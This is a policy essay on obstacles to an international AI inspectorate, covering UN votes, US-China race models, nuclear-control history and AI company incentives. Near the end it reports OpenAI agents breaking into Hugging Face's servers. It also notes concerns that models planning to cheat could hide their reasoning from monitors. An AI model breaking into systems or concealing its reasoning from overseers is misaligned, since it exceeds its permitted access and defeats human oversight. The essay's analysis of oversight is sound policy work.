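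Officials at existing organisations have their own interests, since a new AI body might compete with them for donors, staff and ministers' attention. An official whose agency has just lost a fifth of its posts has a reason to argue that the agency could do the work itself, especially as AI may be one of the few subjects that governments will give new money to.

But officials don't always defend their territory. Tana Johnson, a political scientist, found in *Organizational Progeny* (2014) that officials at existing intergovernmental organisations often help design new ones. They know how to draft a mandate and run a secretariat, which many diplomats don't. Johnson also found that governments tend to have less control over organisations that officials helped design. The IPCC, which the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up in 1988, is a familiar example of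 one organisation growing out of others.

Officials also helped to create the UN's scientific panel on AI. According to Shorouk, an Egyptian newspaper, Guterres chose its 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates after a review by the ITU, UNESCO and the UN's office for digital technologies. The ITU and UNESCO already worked in the panel's field, but helping it was fairly safe for them because it can't write technical standards or take over their programmes. They might be less helpful to a new organisation that could do either.

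Their involvement also gave the United States, which opposed the panel, grounds for criticism. The American diplomat Lauren Lovelace called the panel a major overreach of the UN's mandate and competence, and said her government was concerned that the selection had not been transparent. She added that the United States would not give authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. Officials can make an organisation easier to start, but their help may make a government that already distrusts them trust the new body less.

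Guterres is the most prominent official now asking for a new framework. In November 2026 he called for one with independent and credible oversight, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. He leaves office at the end of 2026, so he would gain little authority from it himself. His successor will have to decide how much effort to put into it.

### The Second Committee vote of November 2026

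The UN General Assembly's Second Committee deals with economic and development questions, and every UN member has a vote in it. In November 2026 it approved a Russian draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports these figures from the UN's press release, "Second Committee Approves 13 Resolutions, amid Divisions over AI Governance, International Trade". Russian outlets, including Kommersant, give 42 abstentions. Russia's UN mission dates the vote to 24 November, the day before the press release.

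Russia sponsored the draft with Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua, and Brazil, China and India were among the countries that voted for it. Its title expressed support for the work of the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue. In its 13 paragraphs, the sponsors affirmed the UN as a place for governments to discuss how AI can help development, and called for human rights to be protected throughout an AI system's life. They left out military uses. CNews reports that they also wanted to widen access for developing countries and prevent a few companies and states from monopolising AI. No published account of the draft mentions inspections, compulsory tests or limits on what developers may build.

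Ireland, speaking for the European Union, objected that the draft departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before governments had discussed the substance. The EU may have meant the intergovernmental consultations that the co-chairs of the second Global Dialogue are due to hold. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural. Britain took the divided vote as proof that the text lacked consensus. The United States complained that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches over others. Japan, Norway, Paraguay and Switzerland also voted against it.

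Russia replied that the draft created no duplicate processes. Its deputy UN ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, accused Western governments of using tricks to delay important decisions. He said they had particularly resisted the passages on sharing technology and helping developing countries. If so, they objected to more than procedure. But a government can oppose sharing technology and still want inspectors in AI laboratories, just as it can support nuclear inspections without giving away reactors.

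Most of the Western opponents had recently supported a larger role for the UN or stricter oversight of AI. Shorouk reports that in February, American allies in Europe and Asia had voted to appoint the scientific panel that the Russian draft was meant to support. In its statement to the *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (EEAS, 2026), the EU welcomed the July meeting as a "unique moment". In September, European Council president António Costa told the General Assembly that the UN should play a "central role" in setting global AI standards, according to The Brussels Times' *EU calls for global AI rules and UN reform amid rising conflicts* (2026).

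Other opponents had gone further. Norway had launched the September 2026 Call with Finland, asking governments to explore a new international institution. Canada was one of 20 countries that called for stronger oversight of AI that month (The Canadian Press, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, 2026). A week after the committee's vote, EU ministers meeting in Brussels called for a global agreement on AI safety (UA.News, *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*). Hungary's technology minister wanted the EU to start the negotiations.

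The draft may also have lost some votes because of its sponsors. The Russian state outlet Sputnik headlined its report *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), and many European governments would hesitate to give Russia a diplomatic success on any subject. Committee votes often depend on something other than what a text is mainly about. In the same round of votes, the United States refused to support a text on sand and dust storms because it mentioned meetings in Tehran.

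A vote for the Russian draft is equally poor evidence of support for strong oversight. Mexico voted in favour but asked others to respect the mandates the General Assembly had already given the panel and the Dialogue. Cuba wanted developing countries to have a meaningful part in making AI and its rules. According to 72news.ru, Russia itself sees no reason for further limits on military AI. Zambia, which co-leads with China a group of countries on AI at the UN, abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take a full part in the next Dialogue.

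The vote shows a practical weakness of working through the UN. European governments and many developing countries both want the UN to have an important role in AI, but they could not agree on a text that imposed almost no obligations. A proposal for inspections would give them much more to disagree about. The full General Assembly will consider the draft in December 2026, but even if it adopts the text, companies will have no new duties.

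American opposition, by contrast, does not depend on this vote. The United States had already voted against appointing the scientific panel and rejected global governance of AI at the Security Council. Those positions concern who should have authority over AI, so a better procedure in the Second Committee would not have changed them.

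## Why might the United States and China not build it?

Before accepting inspectors and binding limits, each government will probably ask whether its country would do better by racing. That depends on how likely the country is to win and how dangerous the government thinks the race is.

### The choice between racing and an agreement

The following example uses invented numbers to show how much a state's position in the race can matter. Suppose two states are developing an AI system that would give the winner a lasting advantage, and each values the possible outcomes as follows.

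| Outcome | Value to each state |
|---|---|
| It wins the race | 100 |
| Both share the result under an agreement | 60 |
| It loses the race | 20 |
| Catastrophe | 0 |

The agreement would give both states time for careful testing but would still leave a 2% risk of catastrophe. It is therefore worth 98% of 60, or 58.8, to each of them.

The value of racing depends on a state's chance of winning and on *r*, the risk that the race ends in catastrophe. If there is no catastrophe, a leader with an 80% chance of winning can expect 84 (80% of the 100 for winning plus 20% of the 20 for losing). Racing is therefore worth 84 × (1 − *r*). At a risk of 30%, racing is worth 58.8, the same as the agreement, so the leader prefers the agreement only if the risk is above 30%.

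| Chance of winning | Value of racing if there is no catastrophe | Risk above which the state prefers an agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 36 | Prefers it at any risk |
| 50% | 60 | 2% |
| 60% | 68 | 14% |
| 80% | 84 | 30% |
| 100% | 100 | 41% |

A leading government could refuse the agreement without being reckless or badly informed. It would race if it put the risk below 10%, as most AI researchers in the 2023 survey did. But two equal rivals that put the risk at 5% would both want the agreement.

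The more a state fears losing, the more attractive it will find a dependable agreement. If losing were as bad as a catastrophe, racing would be worth 80 × (1 − *r*) to the leader, and the leader's threshold would fall to 26.5%. But a state that fears losing will also worry more that its rival will secretly break the agreement.

### How distrust changes the choice

Now suppose each state thinks there is a 50% chance that the other will cheat. If inspectors catch the cheating, the agreement ends and the race resumes where it stopped. If they miss it, the honest state finds out too late, and its chance of winning is 30 percentage points lower than before.

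| Chance that inspectors catch cheating | Leader prefers an agreement above | Equal rivals prefer one above |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30% | 2% |
| 90% | 32% | 6% |
| 50% | 39% | 18% |
| 0% | 46% | 30% |

With no inspectors, for example, there is a 50% chance that the rival is honest and the leader gets 58.8. If the rival cheats, the leader ends up in a race that it now has only a 50% chance of winning, which is worth 60 × (1 − *r*), where *r* is the risk. The average of these two outcomes is less than the value of racing from the start unless the risk is above 46%.

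Without inspections, equal rivals would agree only if the risk were at least 30%. Perfect inspections would lower that threshold to 2%. They would help less if one country were ahead, because they would lower the leader's threshold only to 30%. Better monitoring of chips and data centres could therefore remove an obstacle to agreement and still leave the leader preferring to race.

David Sacks, a top AI adviser to President Trump, has cited distrust as a reason not to negotiate. Broadband Breakfast's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes him saying of China, "we don't have trust and we can't verify". He contrasted this with the Cold War, when the United States could check some Soviet promises.

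The leader may be tempted to cheat. At a risk of 35%, it prefers the agreement, worth 58.8, to an open race, worth 54.6. But continuing in secret would be worth 65 if it were sure to win, so it would gain from cheating unless inspectors had at least a 60% chance of catching it. The state that is behind would gain from cheating only if secret work raised its chance of winning from 20% to at least about 88%. American officials mostly worry about Chinese cheating, but Chinese officials would have at least as much reason to want inspectors in American data centres.

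In this illustration, a state caught cheating just goes back to racing. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a harsher penalty, in which developers who ignore safety may be found out and earn nothing because nobody will use their products. This penalty would make cheating less attractive, but it would be hard to impose on the United States or China while so many other countries depend on their technology.

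### What published models add

The illustration treats the risk of catastrophe as fixed. In "Racing to the Precipice", a model that Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016, the risk depends on how close the race is. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes the model, each team has some level of capability and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. A higher safety level makes a team less likely to win, but if it wins, that level is its chance of avoiding disaster.

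The model also includes "enmity", which measures how much worse it is to lose than to win safely. In the illustration a loser gets 20 and a winner 100, so enmity would be 0.8. When the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's best choice is a safety level equal to its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the leader were any more careful, the team behind could gain by cutting its own safety and overtaking it.

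A leader with a lead of 0.8 could then race with no risk of disaster. With a lead of 0.4 it would accept a 50% chance of disaster, and with no lead it would give up safety altogether. It would prefer the agreement worth 58.8 only if its lead was smaller than about 0.47. A large lead makes racing both safer and more likely to succeed, so the countries best able to make an agreement work may want it least.

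Export controls on chips present the United States with a dilemma. Controls that keep China well behind might let American companies take more care, but they also give the United States less reason to negotiate. If China caught up, both countries would have more to gain from an agreement, but the race would be more dangerous without one. Armstrong and colleagues found that teams may take greater risks when they know more about each other's capabilities, so two governments that compared progress without agreeing on limits might make the race more dangerous.

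In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development*, a 2026 experiment, participants played a simplified AI race and chose between safe and unsafe development. Those who had fallen behind chose the unsafe option more often, and players also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. The side that is behind may want an agreement most but take the most risks without one. The experiment is only suggestive, because governments have more time and advice than people playing a game.

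*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how quickly to advance. The firms can go on racing indefinitely if the risk of disaster is low, but won't if it is high. Hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace. Both results match the illustration, although none of these models can establish how high the risk really is.

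Some philosophers argue that racing is not in a state's interest. Supporters of racing often describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that they overestimate the benefits of winning, and that racing increases the risk of catastrophe and makes the other side more likely to race. If so, it is a mistake for the leading state to compare an agreement with its present chance of winning, because its decision to race will change that chance. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing would make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research, and would probably increase secrecy. An agreement may therefore be harder to reach if a government puts it off until the danger is obvious.

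### The American position

In public, the US government rates its chance of winning as high and the danger as low. Trump told reporters on 26 September 2026 that he would "rather not integrate" American and Chinese work on AI because the United States was far ahead. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, as quoted in *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), a reposted Al Jazeera report. He compared warnings about AI to other fears that he considers hoaxes.

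Three days later he said that governing AI with Xi would make it harder for American companies to build better products than Chinese ones, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*, a Reuters report. At a White House event that week he said of the race, "you're probably not going to have a second place", quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. If he means it, he sees little value in a shared outcome. If the shared outcome in the illustration were worth 30 instead of 60, the leader would refuse an agreement unless the risk of catastrophe was above 65%.

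On 23 September, Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States had taken steps to keep frontier development safe and saw no reason to pause it or constrain it with new global structures, Anews' *US totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence* (2026) reports. His examples of these steps included working with leading laboratories to test new models and setting up clearinghouses to coordinate fixes for cybersecurity flaws. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* quotes him as telling the other governments that American representatives would regulate for Americans and that "you should do the same for your people".

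That argument is about who has the right to make rules, so a government that believed it would object to an international regulator even if neither country were ahead. Kratsios also doubted that international bodies were competent to regulate AI. The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* quotes him as saying, "You cannot govern technology you do not understand." He thought international bodies should share good practice and help countries build their own expertise. But a body with its own testers would understand the technology better, so this is also an argument for giving such a body more staff and access.

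American officials accept that AI carries some risks. After Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026, Treasury Secretary Bessent said the two countries would work on a protocol "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models" (TAG24, *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*). In September the two governments agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents. Neither step would limit what American companies can build. On 19 November, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements to manage, and that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" (Daily Sabah, *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*).

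Trump may also be overestimating the American lead. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution wrote in September that models from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot were nearly as powerful as those from Anthropic and OpenAI (*China is scared of AI*, 2026). If the American chance of winning were 60% instead of 80%, the United States would prefer the illustrative agreement at any risk above 14%. Evidence of a closer race could therefore affect the American decision as much as evidence of greater danger.

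### China's position and its support for WAICO

China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, sounded much more willing to cooperate at the same Security Council meeting. He called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation. He also criticised countries for forming exclusive blocs and making others choose sides, and said AI must not become a game for rich countries and rich people, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】中國常駐聯合國代表傅聰：堅持AI發展與安全並重，不應政治化* (2026). He wanted humans to keep the final decision when AI is used militarily. Neither The Indian Express nor etnet reports him proposing inspections or limits on training.

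A week later China's ambassador to Washington, Xie Feng, said the two countries should "jointly install guardrails and brakes", as quoted in *China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI* (2026). This fits the illustration's prediction for the side that is behind. But Chan gives reasons to doubt that China wants to slow down. Chinese companies have less computing power than their American rivals and are trying to move faster to catch up. They also believe that AI systems capable of rapidly improving themselves are still a long way off. Chinese policymakers seem more concerned with spreading AI through the economy and preventing political instability.

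The illustration also assumes that both sides would share the result equally. If an agreement instead froze the American lead, it might be worth 85 to the United States and only 35 to China. After allowing for the 2% risk of catastrophe under the agreement, China could expect 34.3, less than the 36 it could expect from a race without a catastrophe. China would therefore prefer to race unless the risk of catastrophe from racing was above about 5%.

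Chinese officials suspect that American proposals would do this. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace of development but also wanted to keep American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. Broadband Breakfast reports that China's foreign ministry responded by criticising "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". An account linked to Chinese state media said substantive talks could begin only after the United States had shown that safety rules also worked on its own companies.

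New American restrictions will have added to these suspicions. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department released rules to stop Chinese companies from renting Nvidia chips outside the United States. China threatened to retaliate, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the presidents nevertheless agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, but does not say what these would require. Other coverage gives little sign of a breakthrough. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) emphasises how differently the two presidents approached AI safety.

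WAICO gives China a way to cooperate on terms that suit it. Xi described the organisation as an answer to developing countries' calls for help, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), a Chinese state media report. At its launch he also said countries should oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, which was probably aimed at American chip controls (The Indian Express' *In China’s creation of new global AI body*). Analysts told Reuters that China wanted to be a rule-maker and to offer developing countries an alternative to American technology (Financial Express' *What is WAICO?*). China can pursue these aims without letting foreign inspectors into its laboratories.

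Some observers expect China to object to such access, though they infer this mostly from its rules and interests. China's regulators can already inspect training data and algorithms, and official guidance asks developers to check safety during training. But the rules do not give an independent evaluator a continuing role inside a laboratory, as the technology analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. United States federal law does not give evaluators such a role either.

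The policy writer Anton Leicht argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that checks would be politically very hard for both countries to accept, because outsiders might need access to confidential weights and training methods. In China's case, he adds, inspectors might also look into smuggled chips. China can support WAICO and still keep inspectors out without contradicting itself, because WAICO promises to share AI technology and skills, while inspectors would want to see the newest models before China had chosen to share them.

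### What the November elections could change

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January 2027. Bipartisan talks in the Senate on AI legislation had stalled before the elections, though Republican senator Ted Cruz hoped to resume them afterwards. The Republican speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, had warned that too much regulation would mean losing the race to China.

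Voters are more worried about AI than Trump is. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in September, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought it would be good to slow development. Even so, the news outlet Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local contests. It thought strong AI legislation had become much more likely but would still need Trump's signature. Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to override a veto.

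Congress has even less power over an international institution. The president decides whether to negotiate a treaty, and two-thirds of the Senate must then approve it. Democrats could hold hearings, demand documents and put conditions on spending, but they can't make Trump negotiate. His term runs until January 2029, so the next presidential election may affect the chances of an inspectorate more than this election did.

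A new federal law could still make an agreement easier to reach by requiring the incident reporting that the channel with China would need. Compulsory tests for American models would also meet the demand that the United States first apply safety rules to its own companies. However, Democrats and Republicans have both supported restricting China's access to advanced chips, so a change of the party in power wouldn't necessarily change the American position on the race.

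### From the Baruch Plan to the IAEA

The United States once offered to put a technology in which it led under far stronger international control than governments are now discussing for AI. In June 1946 it alone had nuclear weapons, though only about nine. Its representative, Bernard Baruch, proposed that the UN create an authority to own or manage the world's uranium and the plants that could turn it into bomb material. The authority would have inspectors, and no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

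The Soviet Union disliked the order of these steps. It would have had to stop its own bomb programme and admit inspectors while the United States still had bombs and the knowledge to make more. It also expected to lose votes in the new authority, since most UN members were then friendly to the United States. Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning nuclear weapons and destroying existing ones before arranging controls.

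The United States and the Soviet Union were each asking the other to give up its advantage first. At the end of 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

By 1953 Britain had the bomb too, and both superpowers had tested thermonuclear devices. The Americans no longer had a monopoly to protect, and other countries wanted reactors and might learn from them how to make bombs. That December President Dwight Eisenhower proposed a much more modest agency, which would promote peaceful uses of nuclear energy and hold nuclear material that governments donated. Soviet officials were unenthusiastic at first and argued for a weapons ban instead. The United States began drafting the agency's statute with allies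 and other uranium producers, and the Soviet Union joined the talks later. Governments approved the text in 1956, and the IAEA came into being in July 1957.

| | Baruch Plan, 1946 | IAEA, 1957 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear powers | United States | United States, Soviet Union and Britain |
| Dangerous facilities | An international authority owns or manages them | States keep them |
| Inspections | In every country | Mainly of projects that the agency helps or that states submit |
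| Existing weapons | The United States gives them up at the end | States keep them and can build more |

The two rivals gave up very little for the new agency. They paid dues, supplied experts and offered some nuclear material. The United States pledged 5,000 kg of uranium-235 and the Soviet Union 50 kg, though countries mostly kept arranging supplies directly with one another. Neither rival had to open its weapons plants to inspectors, and both kept building nuclear weapons. The United States had more than 5,000 by 1957. India and some other countries objected that inspectors would check developing countries' reactors while the countries with bombs were exempt.

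The IAEA later became much more powerful, but mainly over countries without nuclear weapons. Under the non-proliferation treaty of 1968, these countries accepted inspections of all their nuclear material, while the five recognised nuclear powers did not have to. The United States and the Soviet Union supported this arrangement despite their rivalry, because neither wanted more countries to have the bomb.

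This history partly supports the thesis, since the rivals created an institution once it no longer threatened their own programmes, and strengthened it where it restrained other states. But Baruch's plan would eventually have ended the American monopoly, which counts against the idea that a leading state will never propose strong controls on itself. Historians disagree about how seriously the United States expected the Soviet Union to accept the plan. The American government may have offered it partly because it knew the monopoly would not last.

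The closest equivalent for AI would be a body that helped countries use the technology and checked that no new developer built dangerous systems, while American and Chinese laboratories were exempt from its checks. Both governments could accept such a body fairly easily. It would somewhat reduce the risk from terrorists and smaller developers, but would do very little about the most capable models, which those laboratories build.

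### Could an institution protect a lead?

Leading states may also have good reasons to build institutions. The political scientist John Ikenberry argued in *After Victory* (2001) that a state with unusual power may accept limits on that power in return for rules that others will still follow when it declines. After 1945, the United States could have used its strength to bargain separately with each weaker country. Instead, it helped found organisations such as the IMF, where it still has enough votes to block major decisions. It likewise accepted partners in Intelsat in return for control during the early years.

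A leader could try the same with AI by asking for more than an equal share. Suppose the agreement in the illustration were worth 75 to the leader and 45 to its rival. After the 2% risk of catastrophe, the leader would get 73.5, so it would prefer the agreement if the risk from racing were above 12.5%. The rival would get 44.1, still more than the 36 it could expect from racing. If both sides kept their promises, some division would suit both whenever racing was more dangerous than the agreement. On this view, the leader refuses because of problems with bargaining and trust, and a better offer might solve them.

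The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 was an unequal bargain of this kind. It limited the American, British and Japanese battleship fleets to a ratio of roughly 5:5:3, which ended an expensive race and kept Japan behind. Leicht points out that the treaty became possible only when Britain could no longer afford the race and the United States had little need for more naval power. Japan resented its lower limit and gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, which suggests that a rival may sign an unequal agreement while it is weak and abandon it once it is stronger.

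Both countries are already building groups around themselves. China leads WAICO, and the United States leads Pax Silica, an initiative to secure the supply of chips, minerals and other things AI needs. On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine partners, including India, Japan and Britain, signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technology and infrastructure, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. In August the US government was reportedly planning to warn partners against joining initiatives whose requirements conflicted with its own, and China replied that countries should be free to choose (Sajid, *China says nations free to choose AI models*, 2026). These groups help each country keep customers and suppliers, but neither group restricts the frontier models its founder builds.

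Leicht doubts that the United States would repeat the bargains it made in the twentieth century. He thinks it needs little from other countries on AI governance and is now unwilling to make even fairly small concessions to allies. Ikenberry's argument also applies best to a leader that expects its power to decline. A government that believes the winner of the AI race will stay ahead permanently has less reason to make concessions now, because it expects to set the terms later.

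The two countries might still cooperate for narrower reasons. The University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) argues that they can make the race safer without slowing it, and that the United States has a security interest in doing so even if it doesn't trust China or share its best models. Both governments fear cyberattacks, and neither would gain if a terrorist group used an AI system to make a biological weapon. They could agree to protect model weights from theft and warn each other about terrorist groups without revealing how their best models work. An inspectorate for their own laboratories would be much harder to justify on these grounds, because a government can guard against terrorists without letting its main rival see what it is building.

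## Why might AI companies not build it?

Even if the United States and China agreed on an inspectorate, it would depend on AI companies. They have the newest models and the training records, and they employ most of the people who understand them. A government can order a company to hand over a model, but outsiders may need weeks of willing help from the company's engineers to test it properly. A company that helps may lose secrets or sales, or end up in court, while a rival that doesn't have to help faces none of these risks. Even so, the heads of some leading companies have asked for international rules that the US government rejects.

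### What disclosure can cost

A company's most valuable secrets include its models' architectures, or internal designs. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times, reports that when Anthropic arranged to give the evaluator METR the employee-like access it had promised, it excluded architectures because of the risk of leaks. OpenAI ran a pilot with METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, and METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share.

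Architecture can matter for safety too. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so people can sometimes catch a model planning to cheat. Some researchers worry about new designs that would let a model reason for longer while writing down less. An evaluator who couldn't ask about architecture might miss such a change. An international body with American and Chinese staff would probably get even less access than METR, because a leak could help a foreign competitor.

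A company that reports honestly can also lose customers, since the first to describe a dangerous failure may look less safe than a rival that kept quiet about the same problem. The report might then become evidence in a lawsuit. If a company writes that its model could help someone make a poison and releases the model anyway, a victim's lawyers can point to the document, which wouldn't exist if the company had never looked for the danger.

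Aviation has a partial solution. American pilots can report their mistakes in confidence to NASA, and the regulator generally doesn't penalise an unintentional breach that a pilot reports promptly. An AI institution could offer companies similar protection, but only if national legislators and courts agreed to respect it.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI and three of its former safety researchers disagree about whether it fired them over their contact with outside evaluators. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired Korbak and two colleagues, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

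OpenAI said the three researchers had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). In a note that appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders referred to a further breach of trust that the researchers had not mentioned, but didn't describe it. They denied firing anyone for raising safety concerns. Balesni said investigators suspected a leak to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher who was helping METR. Hindustan Times reports that the suspected leak concerned model designs. The investigators also found that some of the researchers' messages to Greenblatt were set to disappear.

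Korbak says OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He replied that "talking to METR was my job", as quoted in Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes he was really fired for warning that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni says OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says the company cited her repeated access to an executive's email, and that she had asked it to remove that access. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem. All three deny leaking confidential information, as does Greenblatt.

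OpenAI has not published the evidence from its investigation, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. Either would be a problem for an inspectorate. If the researchers did leak designs, companies have a good reason to restrict what their staff tell inspectors. If they didn't, other staff may conclude it is safer to say little. Korbak wants companies to set clear rules for how employees deal with auditors. An institution would need such rules too, and protection for employees who follow them.

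### Why rivals can't simply agree to slow down

A company that slows down alone can lose its place in the market. In the summer of 2022, Anthropic finished training its first Claude chatbot but held it back to run more safety tests and to avoid starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months later, and the race began anyway. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* estimates that the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Anthropic has since argued that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" (Downes, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*).

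A rule that binds only some companies gives the others an advantage. If American developers had to wait 90 days before using each new model and Chinese developers did not, a Chinese company that was six months behind might soon be only three months behind. A less careful company might eventually take the lead.

Rivals could try to solve this by agreeing to slow down, but competition law may stop them. American law bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise to hold back better products could look like a cartel agreement. Customers who sue successfully can collect three times their losses. Companies have more freedom to do joint research or warn each other about security flaws, because these activities don't necessarily reduce what customers can buy.

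Competition law also protects the public from agreements to be less careful. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI companies could similarly agree to do no more than the minimum on safety. Exempting all "safety agreements" from competition law would therefore be risky unless a public body reviewed them.

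In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that some useful forms of coordination between companies were "legally challenging" and would need government support, though he did not name competition law (Amodei, 2026). A government can require the same delay from every company, so the companies don't have to agree on it with each other. A company that sincerely wants to slow down therefore has a good reason to ask for regulation.

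### What companies have built themselves

Companies can write their own standards faster than governments can negotiate a treaty. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to greet another tree. Two of the main industry efforts are the Frontier Model Forum and the safety commitments companies made in Seoul.

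Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. The Forum supports safety research and writes up good practice. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about security flaws, threats and worrying capabilities. This work is useful and competition law allows it, but the Forum can't inspect its members or delay a release. All six companies are American, so the Forum does nothing to bring Chinese developers under the same standards.

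The Seoul commitments of May 2024 had a wider membership. The first 16 companies included the Forum's six members, Elon Musk's xAI, Mistral in France, Samsung in South Korea and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, in China. Four more joined later, among them Nvidia. The plans they promised, known as safety frameworks, were due before the Paris summit in February 2025. Each company also promised not to develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the model's risks below the level it had called intolerable.

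At least 12 of the 20 companies had published a framework by the end of 2025. Researchers at SaferAI, a French non-profit, graded 12 frameworks on 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries, and gave them low scores, between 8% and 35%. The researchers judged written plans and did not test whether companies followed them, so the scores don't measure how carefully the companies behave.

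Some vagueness was probably unavoidable at first. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, conceded that companies' commitments were "often relatively vague" but compared them to an early version of a product, which a company releases, tests and improves. In his view, critics should ask how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they answer the open questions. Revising a framework is a reasonable way to learn about a new risk, but a company can also use a revision to remove a promise that has become inconvenient.

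Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first framework of its kind, in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind later released similar ones. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, notes that American state laws then adopted the idea. Anthropic's example therefore helped create a legal duty for other companies.

In its original policy, Anthropic also committed to defining each level of danger, and tests that would warn of it, by the time its models reached the level below. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under its third level of protection without publishing the detailed warning tests for the fourth, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic replied that it had revised the policy in 2024 and that the current version defined capability thresholds for the fourth level.

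In February 2026, Anthropic made a larger change when it dropped its commitment not to go ahead with a model if that would be dangerous. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in a critical Tech Trenches blog post, *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. The change is hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise to hold back a model whose risks a company can't control. Kaplan's reasoning may be sound for a single company, but if every company reasons this way, voluntary commitments will fail when the danger and the competition are greatest.

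### What companies have asked governments for

AI executives have been telling governments for years not to rely on the industry. In July 2023, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told the UN Security Council that the leading companies couldn't be trusted to guarantee the safety of their systems (Lederer, 2023, *Exec tells first UN council meeting that big tech can't be trusted*). He called for work on ways to test models for dangerous capabilities and flaws.

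Company staff went further on 28 July 2026, when more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, lists Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety among the signatories. The signatories did not ask any company to slow down immediately. They mainly feared recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors faster than people can understand them.

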